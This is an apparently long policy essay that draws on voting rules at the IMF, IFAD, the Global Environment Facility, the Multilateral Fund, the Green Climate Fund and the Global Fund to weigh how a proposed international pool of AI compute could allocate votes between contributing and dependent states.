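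The International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a United Nations agency that finances farming in poor areas, began work in 1977 with its votes divided equally among rich donors, oil-exporting donors and developing recipients. The oil exporters' contributions later fell far below those of the rich countries, and in the 1990s the members replaced these three voting blocks with individual votes for each state. Some are membership votes, divided equally among all members, and the rest are allocated by contribution. The members created enough membership votes to give developing recipients a third of all IFAD votes from membership votes alone.

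IFAD's membership votes help poor states far more than basic votes do at the IMF. Donors find it much easier to be generous with votes at IFAD because the sums are smaller and an outvoted donor risks only its latest contribution. Contributors would find this harder in a pool that held most of their best chips, because they would risk more if outvoted.

### How long a change in the weights takes

The IMF's Articles require a general review of quotas at least every five years. Its governors approved the last real redistribution, under the 14th review, in December 2010, but it did not come into force until 26 January 2016. In *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, Ranck and Smith attribute much of the delay to the American administration and Congress, which struggled for five years to agree on the package. In December 2015, the Fund's staff were still proposing to give members another six months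 to consent, in *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (IMF, 2015). The same paper also extended the consent period for the 11th review, which had ended in 1998.

A quota cannot change without the member's consent, and by the end of April 2025 two members had still not consented to their increases from the 2010 reform, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ* (2025). A late consent matters little when the member's quota is small, but a member with a large quota can hold up all the others.

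The 15th review ended without a quota increase. In the 16th, the governors chose the least controversial change available, approving a 50% increase for every member on 15 December 2023 that left all shares unchanged. The increase came with a cut in the New Arrangements to Borrow, a credit line that some members provide to the Fund, so that the Fund's total lending capacity would not grow much. Ranck and Smith cite the unchanged American share and the small budgetary cost as reasons for Congress to approve the increase.

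Congress has nonetheless been slow. The increase can take effect only when members with 85% of quotas have consented, so it needs the consent of the United States, which has more than 17%. By the end of April 2025, 109 members with 70.22% of quotas had consented. The Executive Board has repeatedly extended the original deadline of 15 November 2024, most recently to 15 November 2026 in the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). The increase had still not taken effect in October 2026, almost three years after the vote. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was still working to get approval from Congress that month, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

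Progress on redistribution has been slower. When members approved the 2023 increase, they asked the Executive Board to propose by June 2025 ways of realigning quota shares, including a new formula. The Bretton Woods Project (2025), a group that monitors the Fund and the Bank, reported that the finance ministers who guide the Fund had put this off to spring 2026 and settled for a set of principles. The Executive Board considered the resulting Diriyah principles in April 2026. They call for gradual reform that better reflects members' positions in the world economy, protects the poorest members' shares and avoids "excessive change" for any member in a single review. They contain no new formula, and they record disagreement over whether the 2008 formula still meets the standards originally set for it.

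The last principle asks all members to carry out agreed reforms promptly. When ministers endorsed the principles, the United States had still not ratified the 16th review (Bretton Woods Project, 2026).

The 17th review should end in 2028. Ministers meeting in Bangkok in October 2026 called for talks on it to proceed under the Diriyah principles. China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, asked for quick agreement on a new formula and a clear timetable, as TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议* reports. The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026) reports that the Fund is exploring a formula that could raise Ethiopia's share, and that the G-24, a group of developing countries, wants protection for small members. Bessent also wants a new formula. Agreement on replacing the old formula is some progress, but each of these governments presumably wants a different replacement.

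### The complaint and the creditors' reply

The figures give under-represented states a strong case for more votes. Colodenco and colleagues calculate that advanced economies have 60% of the Fund's votes but only 15% of the world's people and just over 40% of its GDP at purchasing power parity, a GDP share that has fallen from 65% in the 1980s. China produces over 18% of world GDP by this measure and Japan 3.5%, yet Japan has slightly more votes. Germany's quota is as large as that of all African countries combined. The G-24 has said that such gaps undermine the Fund's legitimacy. The gaps between votes and GDP would be smaller at market exchange rates, but China's share of votes would still be far below its share of GDP.

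Rising contributors and borrowers both make this complaint, but updating the voting weights would help the contributors and hurt many of the borrowers. If the Fund redistributed every quota by the 2008 formula, China's share of votes would rise from 6.08% to 13.84%, and the American share would fall to 13.99%, too low for a veto. Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and the Middle East would also lose votes, because their economies have grown more slowly than Asia's.

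Colodenco and colleagues look for a quota formula that the present veto holders could accept, so they rule out any that would end the American or European veto or give China one. They quote the economist Paulo Nogueira Batista, who says that "veto power is used to protect veto power." Their preferred formula gives GDP a weight of 85% and variability 15%. Its exponent of 0.903 compresses differences between countries more than the current formula does, so a country with 100 times another's total would have about 64 times its quota share. Developing economies other than China would go from 32.04% to 36.2% of quotas. The proposal is ingenious, but it shows how little room the veto leaves for change.

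Creditors reply that votes should go with responsibility for the Fund's resources. Under the Diriyah principles, representation similarly brings duties such as "effective support of the IMF". Bessent argues that the Fund already has enough money and that future reviews should start from how much it needs. On that view, a member's growth alone does not justify raising its quota, and if total quotas do not rise, its quota can increase only if other members' quotas fall.

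The creditors' argument has some merit, since a fund controlled by its borrowers might lend too freely and lose the confidence of the members that finance it. But the American veto adds little protection against that danger. Advanced economies would still have a majority on ordinary loans if the United States' share of votes fell below 15%, and no member has to pay a larger quota without its consent. The veto mainly protects the distribution of power. The best argument for keeping it is that Congress might otherwise support the Fund less or withdraw the country from it. The long delay over a quota increase that left the veto intact suggests that this is a serious possibility.

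### Weights for a resource that changes in months

By October 2026, 34 months had passed since the Fund's governors approved the 50% increase in quotas. If the world's quarterly additions of compute doubled every nine months, they would grow nearly 14-fold in that time, and about a hundredfold over the five years that the 2010 reform took. Even under a cap, replacing old chips could change the members' shares well before the first review was over.

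The data would also lag. When the IMF (2025) updated its quota database in September 2025, the figures ran only to 2023, and the formula averages most of them over several years. This lag is tolerable for GDP, which rarely changes by more than a few per cent a year. A compute pool with the same lag would allocate votes based on machines that some members had already retired.

The delays arise mainly because legislatures have to approve each new set of quotas, not because votes are weighted. Legislatures would be just as slow under equal votes if every change in contributions needed a new ratification. A pool could avoid this by asking legislatures to ratify a method once and then letting its staff recalculate the votes each quarter from the compute members had delivered. The IBRD's capital increases work in a partly similar way, since each member's votes grow when it subscribes to its new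 shares, without waiting for every large shareholder.

Members of the IMF have never accepted automatic adjustment, and the figures above explain why the United States would refuse it there. In a compute pool, the United States might instead favor automatic adjustment, which would currently give it more votes because its share of newly acquired compute has been rising. China and the smaller contributors might want to freeze the voting weights, perhaps until their own chip production caught up.

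Rapid updating would also tempt members to manipulate the count. A contributor could lend the pool a large block of chips just before an important vote and withdraw them afterwards. Averaging deliveries over a longer period would prevent this, but it would also make voting shares more out of date. Six or twelve months might be a workable compromise for compute, while the three years that the Fund uses for GDP would almost certainly be too long.

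At IFAD, a donor keeps the votes it earned in earlier replenishments. This is reasonable for money that is lent and repaid, but chips return nothing once they are obsolete. If one state supplied 10,000 chips and another supplied 10,000 chips four times as fast three years later, the second would provide 80% of the pool's working capacity, yet permanent votes counted per chip would leave the two states equal. Votes that expired when the chips left service would avoid this and give early contributors a reason to keep replacing their chips.

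## The record of the double majority at the Global Environment Facility

Rich countries supply nearly all the money for the Global Environment Facility (GEF), and developing countries receive it as grants for projects with worldwide benefits, such as protecting species or cutting emissions. Since 1994, the GEF's governing Council has been able to decide by double majority when its members can't agree, but it seems never to have done so.

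### From a World Bank pilot to two counts

In September 1989 France's finance minister offered the World Bank 900 million francs over three years for environmental projects. *Restructuring the Global Environment Facility* (Sjoberg, 1999) describes the meetings that followed. In November 1990, 27 delegations, nine of them from developing countries, agreed on a three-year pilot with about $1 billion. The World Bank ran the pilot with two United Nations agencies. Each participating government had to contribute at least 4 million SDRs. The founders saw this as a way to make every participant a partner rather than a recipient of charity.

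Developing countries gained leverage from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, where governments signed treaties on climate change and biodiversity that could not work without developing countries' participation. They asked for a large "Green Fund" and wanted the members of each treaty, most of them developing countries, to control the money spent under it. Donors refused to join any body in which they would be a minority in decisions about how to spend their money. As a compromise, both treaties accepted the GEF as an interim source of finance, on condition that it opened its membership and reformed its governance. GEF participants had already agreed in April 1992 to adopt neither one country, one vote nor a purely contribution-weighted system.

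Reaching a compromise took almost two more years. At a meeting in Rome in March 1993, donors favoured a single count that combined basic votes with votes based on contributions, as at the IMF. The Group of 77 (G-77), the developing countries' negotiating bloc, rejected any weighting by contribution. Two months later, in Beijing, it accepted a double majority. Sjoberg's explanation is that developing countries also wanted a large fund and had realised that tying votes to contributions gave donors a reason to pay. They could accept a count of contributions if it did not dominate.

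The two sides still disagreed about the threshold. The G-77 wanted a simple majority on each count, and donors wanted 60% to 75%. They also argued over the number of Council seats and over who would chair the meetings. The negotiations over votes became hard to separate from those over money. Negotiators had talked of raising $2.8 billion to $4.2 billion, but the United States could not find its share. France and Germany had tied their contributions to the American one, and the target fell to $2 billion. At Cartagena in December 1993, a rumour spread that one rich country had drawn up a price list showing how much each concession on governance would cost in pledges. The meeting collapsed when France and Germany could not confirm their contributions.

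In Geneva the following March, one negotiator from each side met with the GEF's chairman, Mohamed El-Ashry, who eventually wrote a two-page compromise. It set the threshold at 60% and gave developing countries more Council seats than developed ones. The chief executive and an elected member would share the chair. Donors then pledged the $2 billion. Some of their delegates thought the agreement was very good, while others told Sjoberg that they had given away too much.

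The developing countries won this much because they bargained before the treaties were permanently tied to the GEF. This supports the case that dependent states should settle a compute pool's voting rule before they accept a cap on compute.

### How the two counts work

The *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2011), the GEF's founding document, requires the Council to seek consensus first. If "all practicable efforts" fail, any member may demand a formal vote. To pass, a proposal then needs the support of states that make up 60% of all participants and have supplied 60% of all contributions. Both percentages are based on these totals, not on the votes cast, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The GEF has 186 member countries, so a proposal needs the support of 112, and 75 can block it. Donors that have supplied more than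 40% of the contributions can also block it.

No single donor came close to the 40% needed to block a decision in 1994. The United States pledged about 22% of the money, Japan 21% and Germany 12%. On those pledges alone, the United States and Japan could have blocked a decision together. Eight developing countries together pledged about 2.4%. To pass, a decision therefore needed the support of dozens of recipients and most of the large donors.

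A donor's votes depend on the total it has paid since the pilot began, not on what it has pledged. A donor that stops giving keeps the votes it has earned, although its share shrinks as others pay more. Under the Instrument, donors also get credit for some projects they financed alongside the pilot without paying into it. This suited the United States, which had refused to put money into the pilot's core fund and had run parallel projects through its own aid agency. A large holder of chips might likewise ask for votes in return for computing time given directly to states of its choice. The pool would attract more contributors if it agreed, but it would be granting votes for compute it had no say in allocating.

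The Council has 32 members, each representing a constituency: 16 from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. In a formal vote, a Council member casts the votes of every country in the constituency, rather than one vote for the seat, and may split them if the countries disagree. An IMF director cannot split votes this way. A small state in a GEF constituency therefore keeps its own vote even when a larger neighbour holds the seat.

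Seats matter more in ordinary business. The Council needs two-thirds of its members for a quorum, so either the developing or the developed countries can prevent a meeting by staying away. Any four members who think a project breaks the GEF's policies can also have it held back until the next meeting, and it can proceed only if the Council then finds that it complies. Members that expect to lose a vote can use these powers, but only to delay or prevent action.

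A formal vote is slow because the Council's current rules of procedure (GEF 2024) require members to receive the written motion at one meeting and vote at the next. Regular meetings take place in June and December. Between meetings, the chief executive can propose a decision by mail, which passes after at least two weeks if nobody objects. One objection moves the decision to the agenda of the next meeting. Such a wait is manageable for environmental projects that run for years. In a compute pool, the same procedure would let any member hold up another's request for months while the chip-hours went unused.

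The voting rule is very hard to change. An amendment to the Instrument requires a consensus of the Assembly, where all members sit, and then the approval of the World Bank and the two UN agencies. Donors therefore cannot remove recipients' protection on their own, but the rule would also be hard to fix if it stopped working.

### Three decades of consensus

Jakobeit's *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank* (2004) found that the Council had taken no formal votes since 1994. Lattanzio's *International Environmental Financing* (2011), a report for the US Congress, also states that the Council had never held a formal vote. The evidence for later years is less explicit. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *Global Environment Facility Fund (GEF)* describes all Council decisions as consensual, meaning that no member objects to the final outcome.

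In practice, the Council may be able to proceed over an objection. In 2020 China opposed a project in Bhutan because of a border dispute. According to a news post on Drive to Kerala (2020), most members supported Bhutan, and the Council adopted its work programme with a footnote recording China's objection. If this second-hand account is right, one large country could not use the consensus rule as a veto, even though nobody called a vote.

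Such informality is common. Lockwood Payton (2010) notes that almost all international organisations have voting rules in their charters, but many reach decisions without using them. The rules may still affect those decisions. Jakobeit cites the political scientist Ngaire Woods, who argues that members keep an informal tally of how a vote would go. Members who would lose have a reason to settle, and a group that could block the proposal has a reason to hold out for changes. On this account, the GEF's recipients have influence because they could defeat a proposal in the count of states, whereas richer shareholders could outvote borrowers at the World Bank.

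The argument is plausible, but the absence of votes does not prove it, because the World Bank's board also decides mostly by consensus, even though it uses weighted voting. Better evidence would be a series of disputes in which a majority of states opposed the countries that contributed most of the money, and the Council then changed the proposal. The Bhutan case does not provide such evidence, since China would probably have lost under any of the usual rules.

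Members seem fairly content with the arrangement. In the GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of the GEF Partnership and Governance Structure* (2018), 73% of survey respondents said the GEF was effectively governed overall. Only 123 responded, about a third of those invited, and they included GEF staff and partner agencies. The evaluation also records continuing concerns about representation, efficiency, accountability and transparency, and finds that the written rules no longer fully match how the GEF operates.

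The double majority does little for a government that can't judge the proposals it votes on. Jakobeit reports that some Council members from developing countries lacked the technical knowledge and staff to argue their case, and that frequent changes of personnel made this worse. An earlier study by the GEF Independent Evaluation Office found that problems within constituencies weakened members' sense of ownership. Lack of expertise would probably be a bigger problem in a compute pool, because the specialists who can assess a request for chips work mainly in the countries that have the chips. Paying for independent technical advisers to the dependent states might help them as much as a few extra seats would.

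### What donors settle before the Council meets

The Council can only divide the money that donors provide, and donors decide the amount in replenishment talks every four years. In December 1992 the GEF's participants abolished the 4 million SDR membership fee, which let poor states join. Three months later, donors set the same sum as the minimum contribution for full participation in the first replenishment talks, and admitted countries that contributed less only as observers.

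The talks for the ninth replenishment (GEF-9) had a similar structure. Participants discussed a minimum contribution for taking part and ways to share the burden (GEF, 2025). Representatives of recipient governments did attend the January 2026 meeting in Bonn (GEF, 2026). The resulting package contained an investment strategy, policy recommendations and a model for allocating resources (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026). It reached the Council in June 2026, after the pledging session, and Council members generally welcomed it.

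Donors therefore largely decide the size of the fund and its broad priorities in these talks. The Council could in principle reject such a package, but recipients would then risk losing the money attached to it. Donors still face some limits, because the members of the environmental treaties, mostly developing countries, set policies and eligibility criteria that the GEF must follow, and the Council approves the programme of projects.

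Donors can also withhold money after they have pledged it. The terms of the 1994 replenishment let a government make part of its pledge conditional on its legislature's approval. If a donor responsible for more than 20% of the total fell behind a set schedule, every other donor could defer part of its own contribution. Only the United States and Japan were large enough to trigger this clause. It protected the other donors from having to pay while the biggest donor did not, but a delay in one legislature could also hold up contributions from every donor.

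A similar clause in a compute pool would be dangerous for dependent states. If the largest contributor were late in releasing its chips, the others could withhold theirs too, and the supply might stop without a decision that the dependent states could vote on. Those states would need a reserve of chip-hours already under the pool's control, or a promise from the smaller contributors to deliver even if the largest is late.

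### The formula for dividing the money

Since 2006 the GEF has used a formula to divide part of its money among countries. The present version, the System for Transparent Allocation of Resources (STAR), began with the replenishment of 2010. In its original form, it gave each country a score in each of three fields (biodiversity, climate change and land degradation):

country score = benefits^0.8 × performance^1.0 × income^−0.04

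"Benefits" measures how much a country could contribute to the global environment, for instance because it has many rare species. "Performance" reflects its policies, its institutions and its record with earlier projects. "Income" is GDP per head. A country's share of the money is its score divided by the total of all countries' scores, before adjustments for minimum and maximum amounts.

Other things being equal, a country with twice another's potential benefits gets about 1.74 times as much money, and one with twice the performance score gets twice as much. Income mattered very little at first. A country ten times as rich as another received only about 9% less. Later replenishments gave income more weight, which helps the poorest countries.

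Unlike the IMF's quotas, the GEF's formula has no term that rewards a country for paying in. A compute pool's formula might combine population, unmet demand and income. Adding a performance term would be riskier, because contributors could use it to favour governments whose AI policies or alliances they liked. The GEF's performance term encourages states to use grants well, but it relies partly on the World Bank's ratings of their policies.

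The Council formally controls the formula, because the Instrument makes it responsible for directing the use of funds, but in practice changes come through the replenishment package. The GEF-9 package also has goals for particular groups. The IISD's *GEF-9 Replenishment Represents Renewed Confidence in Multilateralism* lists 35% of resources for the least developed countries and small island states, and 20% for Indigenous Peoples and local communities. Once members have accepted such a package, the Council does not need to argue over each country's share twice a year. This may explain the Council's long run of consensus better than the double majority does.

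States that depend on the pool for compute would therefore gain more from a veto over changes to the allocation formula than from a veto over individual grants. Recipient states at the GEF have a veto over the formula only indirectly, through a Council vote on a package that donors have already linked to their pledges.

### The replenishment of 2026

GEF-9 covers July 2026 to June 2030, according to the GEF's *Four-year financing commitment supports accelerated action by developing countries*. Donors initially agreed on $3.9 billion, about 27% less than the $5.33 billion of the previous round and less than the $4.34 billion of 2010, even before adjusting for inflation. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that several Council members were disappointed, although donors could add to their pledges until the World Bank adopted the final resolution.

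The largest donors to the previous round were Germany, Japan and the United States, in that order, according to a news article on Little Bunker (2026). The same article reports that several rich governments, most recently Britain's, have cut environmental finance to pay for defence. France has pledged €180 million to the new round, according to the GEF. In a speech summarised by GEF (2026), Germany's development minister, Reem Alabali Radovan, urged traditional donors to keep up their support and emerging economies to take on more responsibility.

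President Trump cut international climate finance, yet Congress approved another $150 million for the GEF. The article on Little Bunker links this to the GEF's "refocus on non-climate priorities" in line with guidance from the US Treasury. If that is accurate, the United States influenced the GEF's priorities without a formal vote and with far less than 40% of the contributions. As at the World Bank's fund for poor countries, a donor can give less, and the double majority does not protect recipients from that.

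The smaller total also shows the limits of rewarding contributions with votes. The G-77 accepted weighting votes by contributions in 1993 partly to encourage generosity, and funding rose with each replenishment up to 2010. But a donor that cuts its next pledge keeps its old votes, so the immediate penalty is small. Counting only the last one or two replenishments would give donors a stronger reason to keep paying, but it would also give a new or returning donor much more influence very quickly.

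### Two funds that vote by group

Other environmental funds require agreement from both rich and poor countries without weighting votes by contribution. The oldest is the Multilateral Fund, which governments set up in 1990 to help developing countries comply with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its executive committee has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones. If consensus fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the 14 votes and a majority within each group, so four members of either group can block it.

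Developed countries provide all of the fund's money, but a large donor has only one of the seven votes in its group. According to Jakobeit, the fears that both sides had voiced before the fund opened soon became irrelevant, and up to 2004 it had always decided by consensus. But its task was unusually clear, because it paid the extra cost of replacing particular chemicals. Donors could estimate how much of that work remained, whereas demand for compute has no such natural limit.

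The Green Climate Fund, a larger and newer source of climate finance, has a board of 24, with 12 members from each group. In its early years, the board had no voting procedure for when consensus failed. A board meeting in July 2018 ended without approving any projects, after long disputes over the agenda, and the executive director resigned. The following year, the board agreed that, as a last resort, a proposal could pass with four-fifths of the members present and voting. Five opponents can therefore always block a proposal. When all 24 members vote, a proposal needs 20 votes, so neither group can pass one without at least eight members of the other.

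The Green Climate Fund's experience before 2019 is stronger evidence for having some voting rule than the GEF's quiet record is. The fund's members also sought consensus, but a large majority could not credibly threaten to outvote a holdout.

The Green Climate Fund also weakens the claim that donors will pay only if larger contributions bring more votes. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office noted in its 2018 evaluation that donors had pledged far more to the fund than to the GEF. They evidently accepted a board that gave the largest donor no more votes than any other seat, provided that donors could block decisions as a group and decide how much to contribute.

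### A model or an exception

Writing for Germany's development ministry, which wanted to introduce a double majority at the World Bank, Jakobeit asked whether the GEF was a model for other institutions or an exception. Under the modest trial proposed, the Bank's board would use a double majority for two years to decide on projects, programmes and staffing. General policy and the budget would be excluded to avoid endangering the Bank's credit rating. Directors who represented both rich and poor countries would cast a separate vote for each group.

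Jakobeit argues that the World Bank is more unusual than the GEF. At the Inter-American Development Bank, for example, a capital increase or the choice of a president requires a special majority of the member countries in the region, and lenders still trust the bank. The World Bank nevertheless kept its weighted voting. The United States alone could have vetoed a change, and the large shareholders had little to gain from one.

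Jakobeit's history of the GEF helps explain the different outcomes. The World Bank's founders could lend on their own terms in 1944 because borrowers needed the money more than the founders needed them. By the late 1980s, rich countries wanted something that only developing countries could deliver, such as keeping their forests standing. This is why environmental funds commonly use double majorities and equal groups. These rules are a reasonable model wherever contributors need recipients to act or refrain from acting, even though they look unusual compared with those of banks.

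A worldwide cap on compute would create that kind of need. The GEF's second count would still suit the pool badly, because it protects donors as a group only while none of them is as dominant as the United States would be in a pool. Counting contributors by head, as the Multilateral Fund does, would avoid this problem. So would limiting any one state's share of the second count to 40%, because the largest contributor would then need at least one other to block a decision. Either change would remove the veto that the unmodified rule would give the United States, which would have to want the cap on compute enough to give up that veto.

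## The record of donor and recipient groups on the Global Fund board

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria gives no donor more than one vote, however much it pays. The United States has supplied about a third of the fund's money since it began work in 2002, and has one of the board's 20 votes. As at the Multilateral Fund, decisions need the support of both a donor group and a recipient group, but at the Global Fund these groups also include charities, companies and people living with the diseases. Since 2025 the groups have had to deal with a sharp fall in donor funding.

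### Twenty votes in two groups

The Global Fund is a foundation under Swiss law, so its founders could easily give votes to bodies other than states. The bylaws of the Global Fund (2022) divide the votes equally:

- The donor group has eight seats for governments, one for private foundations and one for companies.
- The implementer group, named for those who receive and carry out the grants, has seven seats for developing countries. It also has one each for NGOs from developing countries, NGOs from developed countries, and people who live with HIV or come from communities affected by tuberculosis or malaria.

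Eight more members sit on the board without a vote, including the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, which holds the money.

The board must try to reach consensus first. If it fails, any voting member can call a vote, and a motion then needs two-thirds of the members present in each group. When everyone attends, that means seven of the ten donors and seven of the ten implementers, so any four members of one group can block a motion. The United States needs the support of three other donors to stop a decision. The same majorities apply to changes in the bylaws, so neither group can rewrite the voting rule without the other.

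The board can also pass a motion without a formal vote, unless four members of either the donor group or the implementer group object. The bylaws make an exception for a motion to refuse funding, which fails only if four members of each group object. Grants are therefore easier to block than refusals. This makes some sense for money, which the Fund can still spend later. A compute pool can't store unused chip-hours, so it should probably make refusals easier to block than grants.

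Bernard Rivers, who founded the watchdog Aidspan and attended the board's meetings for a decade, thinks the rule makes blocking too easy. *Options for Reforming the Global Fund Board* (Rivers 2014) reports that delegations have sometimes threatened to organise a blocking minority to get their way. None of the six similar organisations he examined had such a restrictive rule. He recommends requiring two-thirds of the whole board, regardless of group. About 6% of possible combinations of yes and no votes would then pass a motion, compared with about 3% now.

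The change would also let a united donor group pass a motion with the support of four implementers instead of seven. Rivers argues that this no longer matters because everyone now accepts that rich governments must not push through whatever they want, but that argument is harder to believe today than it was in 2014.

The board has agreed to relax its voting rule for one decision, the choice of an executive director, which normally requires two-thirds of each group. If the last remaining candidate falls short, the procedures described by the Global Fund (2026) lower the threshold in steps, first to two-thirds of the whole board with a majority in each group, then to two-thirds of the whole board, and finally to a simple majority of it. At the last step, ten donors and one implementer could appoint the director. The procedure guarantees a result, but a united group has less reason to compromise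 early if it expects to need only one vote from the other side later. A compute pool could use a similar procedure for decisions it can't leave open, though dependent states would be unwise to accept it for allocating compute.

### How each group fills its seats

The donors divide their eight government seats by a formula, set out in the Global Fund's *Donor Group revised process for public donor seat allocation* (2018). They calculate each donor's share of contributions over nine years, weighting the current replenishment at 50%, the three years before it at 30% and the three years before that at 20%. Money pledged but not yet paid counts at 80% of its value.

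Any donor, or constituency of donors, with at least 12.5% of total contributions is guaranteed a seat. The group then divides the remaining contributions by the number of remaining seats to set a new threshold. For example, if one donor has given 33%, the other 67% divided by seven seats gives a threshold of 9.57%. This repeats until all the seats are filled, and a constituency with less than 6% normally doesn't get one.

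A donor can therefore buy one seat but not a second. A government that provides 33% has the same vote as one that provides 12.5%. The donors repeat the calculation every three years, and no legislature has to ratify the result, which avoids the delays that quota changes have faced at the IMF. The formula would need some adjustment for compute. With one contributor at 72% and a minimum of 6% per seat, the other contributors could fill at most four of the seven remaining seats.

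France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States currently have their own seats, while other governments share seats. On the implementers' side, each of the WHO's six regions has a seat and Africa has a second one. *Global constitutionalism, applied to global health governance* calculates that Burundi, which shares its constituency's vote with 19 other countries, has 0.25% of the board's votes, compared with 5% for the United States. Together, about 20 high-income countries have as many votes as some 170 others.

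Each region chooses its own representative, who need not work for a government. According to the Global Fund's *Board* page, ministers or senior officials hold both African seats and the one for South-East Asia. Latin America's member is an independent consultant, and the Western Pacific's manages health programmes for a theatre organisation. Choosing someone from outside government may give a region more expertise than its ministries could spare, but the person casting a state's twentieth of a vote may then be someone its government can't instruct.

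### New donors without a vote

In 2017, China, India, Kuwait, Qatar, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Korea had no place on the board, though all seven had given or pledged money. Garmaise reports in *Non-Voting Seat for New Public Donors Created on Global Fund Board* that they had contributed just over $500 million by 2016, nearly two-thirds of it from Russia. They also made the distinction between donors and recipients less clear, since Russia and China had once received grants and India still did.

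In November 2017 the board took a non-voting seat once reserved for a Swiss citizen and gave it to unrepresented donors that had each pledged at least $10 million. Everyone described this as an interim measure. The board could instead have added seats, which would have upset the balance between donor and recipient groups, or made existing donors share theirs.

The existing donors decide the terms on which others may join a voting constituency. The donor group had proposed that a newcomer should qualify by giving $50 million in each of two consecutive replenishments. The board didn't endorse the proposal, and in March 2018 the donors adopted a stricter rule that required $200 million over two replenishments, with at least $50 million in the first. The donors called this a small share of the Fund's needs, but among the seven outsiders, those that had announced pledges for 2017–2019 had promised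 no more than $20 million each. A voting constituency may also admit a new donor at any time, however much that donor has paid, if both sides agree.

South Korea still represented the non-voting donors in 2024, according to a Global Fund participant list. It became a voting donor only after the February 2026 board meeting, more than eight years after the interim measure, and shares a seat with Japan. Qatar now represents the non-voting donors.

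A slow entry procedure does limited harm when the newcomers are small, but a fast-growing contributor to a compute pool could withhold its chips if it were kept out of the voting seats for eight years. The donors' formula would work better without the waiting period because it already gives recent contributions the most weight.

### Africa's request for another seat

The two African constituencies want at least one more voting seat. Their joint secretariat, the African Constituency Bureau, points out that the two seats cover 46 countries with about 1.2 billion people, 70% of the world's people living with HIV and 96% of its malaria cases. These countries receive more than 70% of the Global Fund's money but have a fifth of the implementers' votes, or a tenth of all votes on the board.

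The Bureau's most practical argument is that one person can't represent countries that want different things. South Africa and South Sudan share a constituency, but in a debate on how the Fund buys medicines, South Africa wants support for its own drug industry. South Sudan has no such industry and wants to build institutions that the Fund would trust with grants. Until recently, only UN agencies had managed the Fund's grants there.

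Some critics reply that Africans are already heard through the NGO and community seats. The Bureau answers that these groups can't speak for governments, which make the laws and will have to pay for treatment when the grants end. Others count the Eastern Mediterranean seat as partly African, because its region includes North Africa. The Bureau objects that North Africa has different epidemics and that it would be odd for Middle Eastern countries to represent Africans.

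Academic support has not won Africa another seat. Wits University's *At least one more governmental seat for Africa* (2025) summarises a *BMJ Global Health* article that makes the same request. Garrett Wallace Brown, who led the research for the article, says that greater African representation has been "shut down". The African constituencies still represented 46 countries through two seats at the July 2026 meeting, according to the African Constituency Bureau's *Africa's Voice at the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026).

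A third seat would let the African governments block a motion with one ally among the implementers instead of two, even if the implementer group grew to 11 members. The donors' power to block would not change, because the two groups vote separately. On paper, the other implementers would lose most, since the African governments could more easily block motions that the others wanted.

The claim that countries should have votes in proportion to the money they receive is harder to assess. A compute pool that applied this rule strictly would give the most votes to the states that used the most compute. The argument about the number of countries per seat is better, because a seat shared by more than 20 countries gives each of them very little influence, whatever share of the money they receive.

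### What the board leaves to a formula

If board members bargained over each country's grant, two votes in 20 would be a poor basis for winning 70% of the money. Africa gets that much because the board doesn't divide the money by bargaining. The process has several stages:

1. After a replenishment, the board approves the total available for countries.
2. The secretariat divides it by a method that the board has already approved, based mainly on how much disease each country has and how poor it is.
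3. The secretariat makes limited adjustments for problems that the formula misses.
4. Each country proposes how to use its allocation, and the Technical Review Panel, a group of independent experts, judges the proposal and makes a recommendation.
5. The board approves the funding.

The board had already settled the allocation method in November 2024, more than a year before it knew how much money there would be to divide. This made it harder for members to offer support for the total in exchange for changes to the formula. At the third stage, the secretariat could move up to 2% of the money for the 2026–2028 allocations. The Global Fund's *Meeting Report 54th Board Meeting* (2026) states that the secretariat moved about 1%, to fill the most serious gaps in malaria programmes.

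Members can't easily use such a system to reward an ally or punish an opponent, since they would have to change the method for everyone or overrule the experts in public. It also saves time. Under a decision in the Global Fund's *Fifty-third Board Meeting* record, the secretariat may move money between grants for the same disease in one country, provided that the panel approves any material change. The board approved 45 decisions between November 2024 and late January 2026, about three a month, according to a Global Fund status report (2026).

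That record partly answers the complaint from interviewees in *Understanding the political economy of reforming global health initiatives* that large, balanced boards are slow. Rivers's description of the meetings suggests that the complaint is still fair for difficult questions. As many as 150 people may be in the room, and a member who asks to speak may wait half an hour, by which time the discussion has moved on. Much of the negotiation happens before the meetings. GFAN (2025), a network of advocates for the Fund, describes delegations circulating statements, meeting in advance and rewriting proposed decisions until nearly everyone can accept them.

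Compute has no obvious equivalent of a disease count. The Global Fund can use health agencies' estimates of how many people have HIV, which don't depend on what a government asks for. A compute pool could use population and income, which others already measure, and limit disputed measures of need to a small adjustment like the Fund's 2%. An expert panel could then check whether a state's proposed projects were technically sound, without deciding how much compute the state deserved.

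The formula doesn't cover total funding, the purposes for which donors may reserve money, or which countries should stop receiving grants, and members still argue over these decisions.

### The board under strain

In early 2025 the United States froze foreign aid, and other donors were also cutting back. The Global Fund can't borrow to pay for grants, so it depends on donors turning their pledges into cash on time. In May the secretariat began a review that cut $1.4 billion from grants already under way. Recipient countries' allocations were based on a formula that both groups had approved, but this didn't protect them from a shortage of cash.

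The next replenishment also fell short, raising $12.64 billion against a target of $18 billion (Sassmannshausen 2026, *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director*). Britain was among the donors that reduced their commitments, pledging £850 million (allAfrica, *UK Government Pledges £850m to the Global Fund Replenishment*). Country allocations for the new period came to $10.78 billion, 9.3% below their level after the 2025 cuts.

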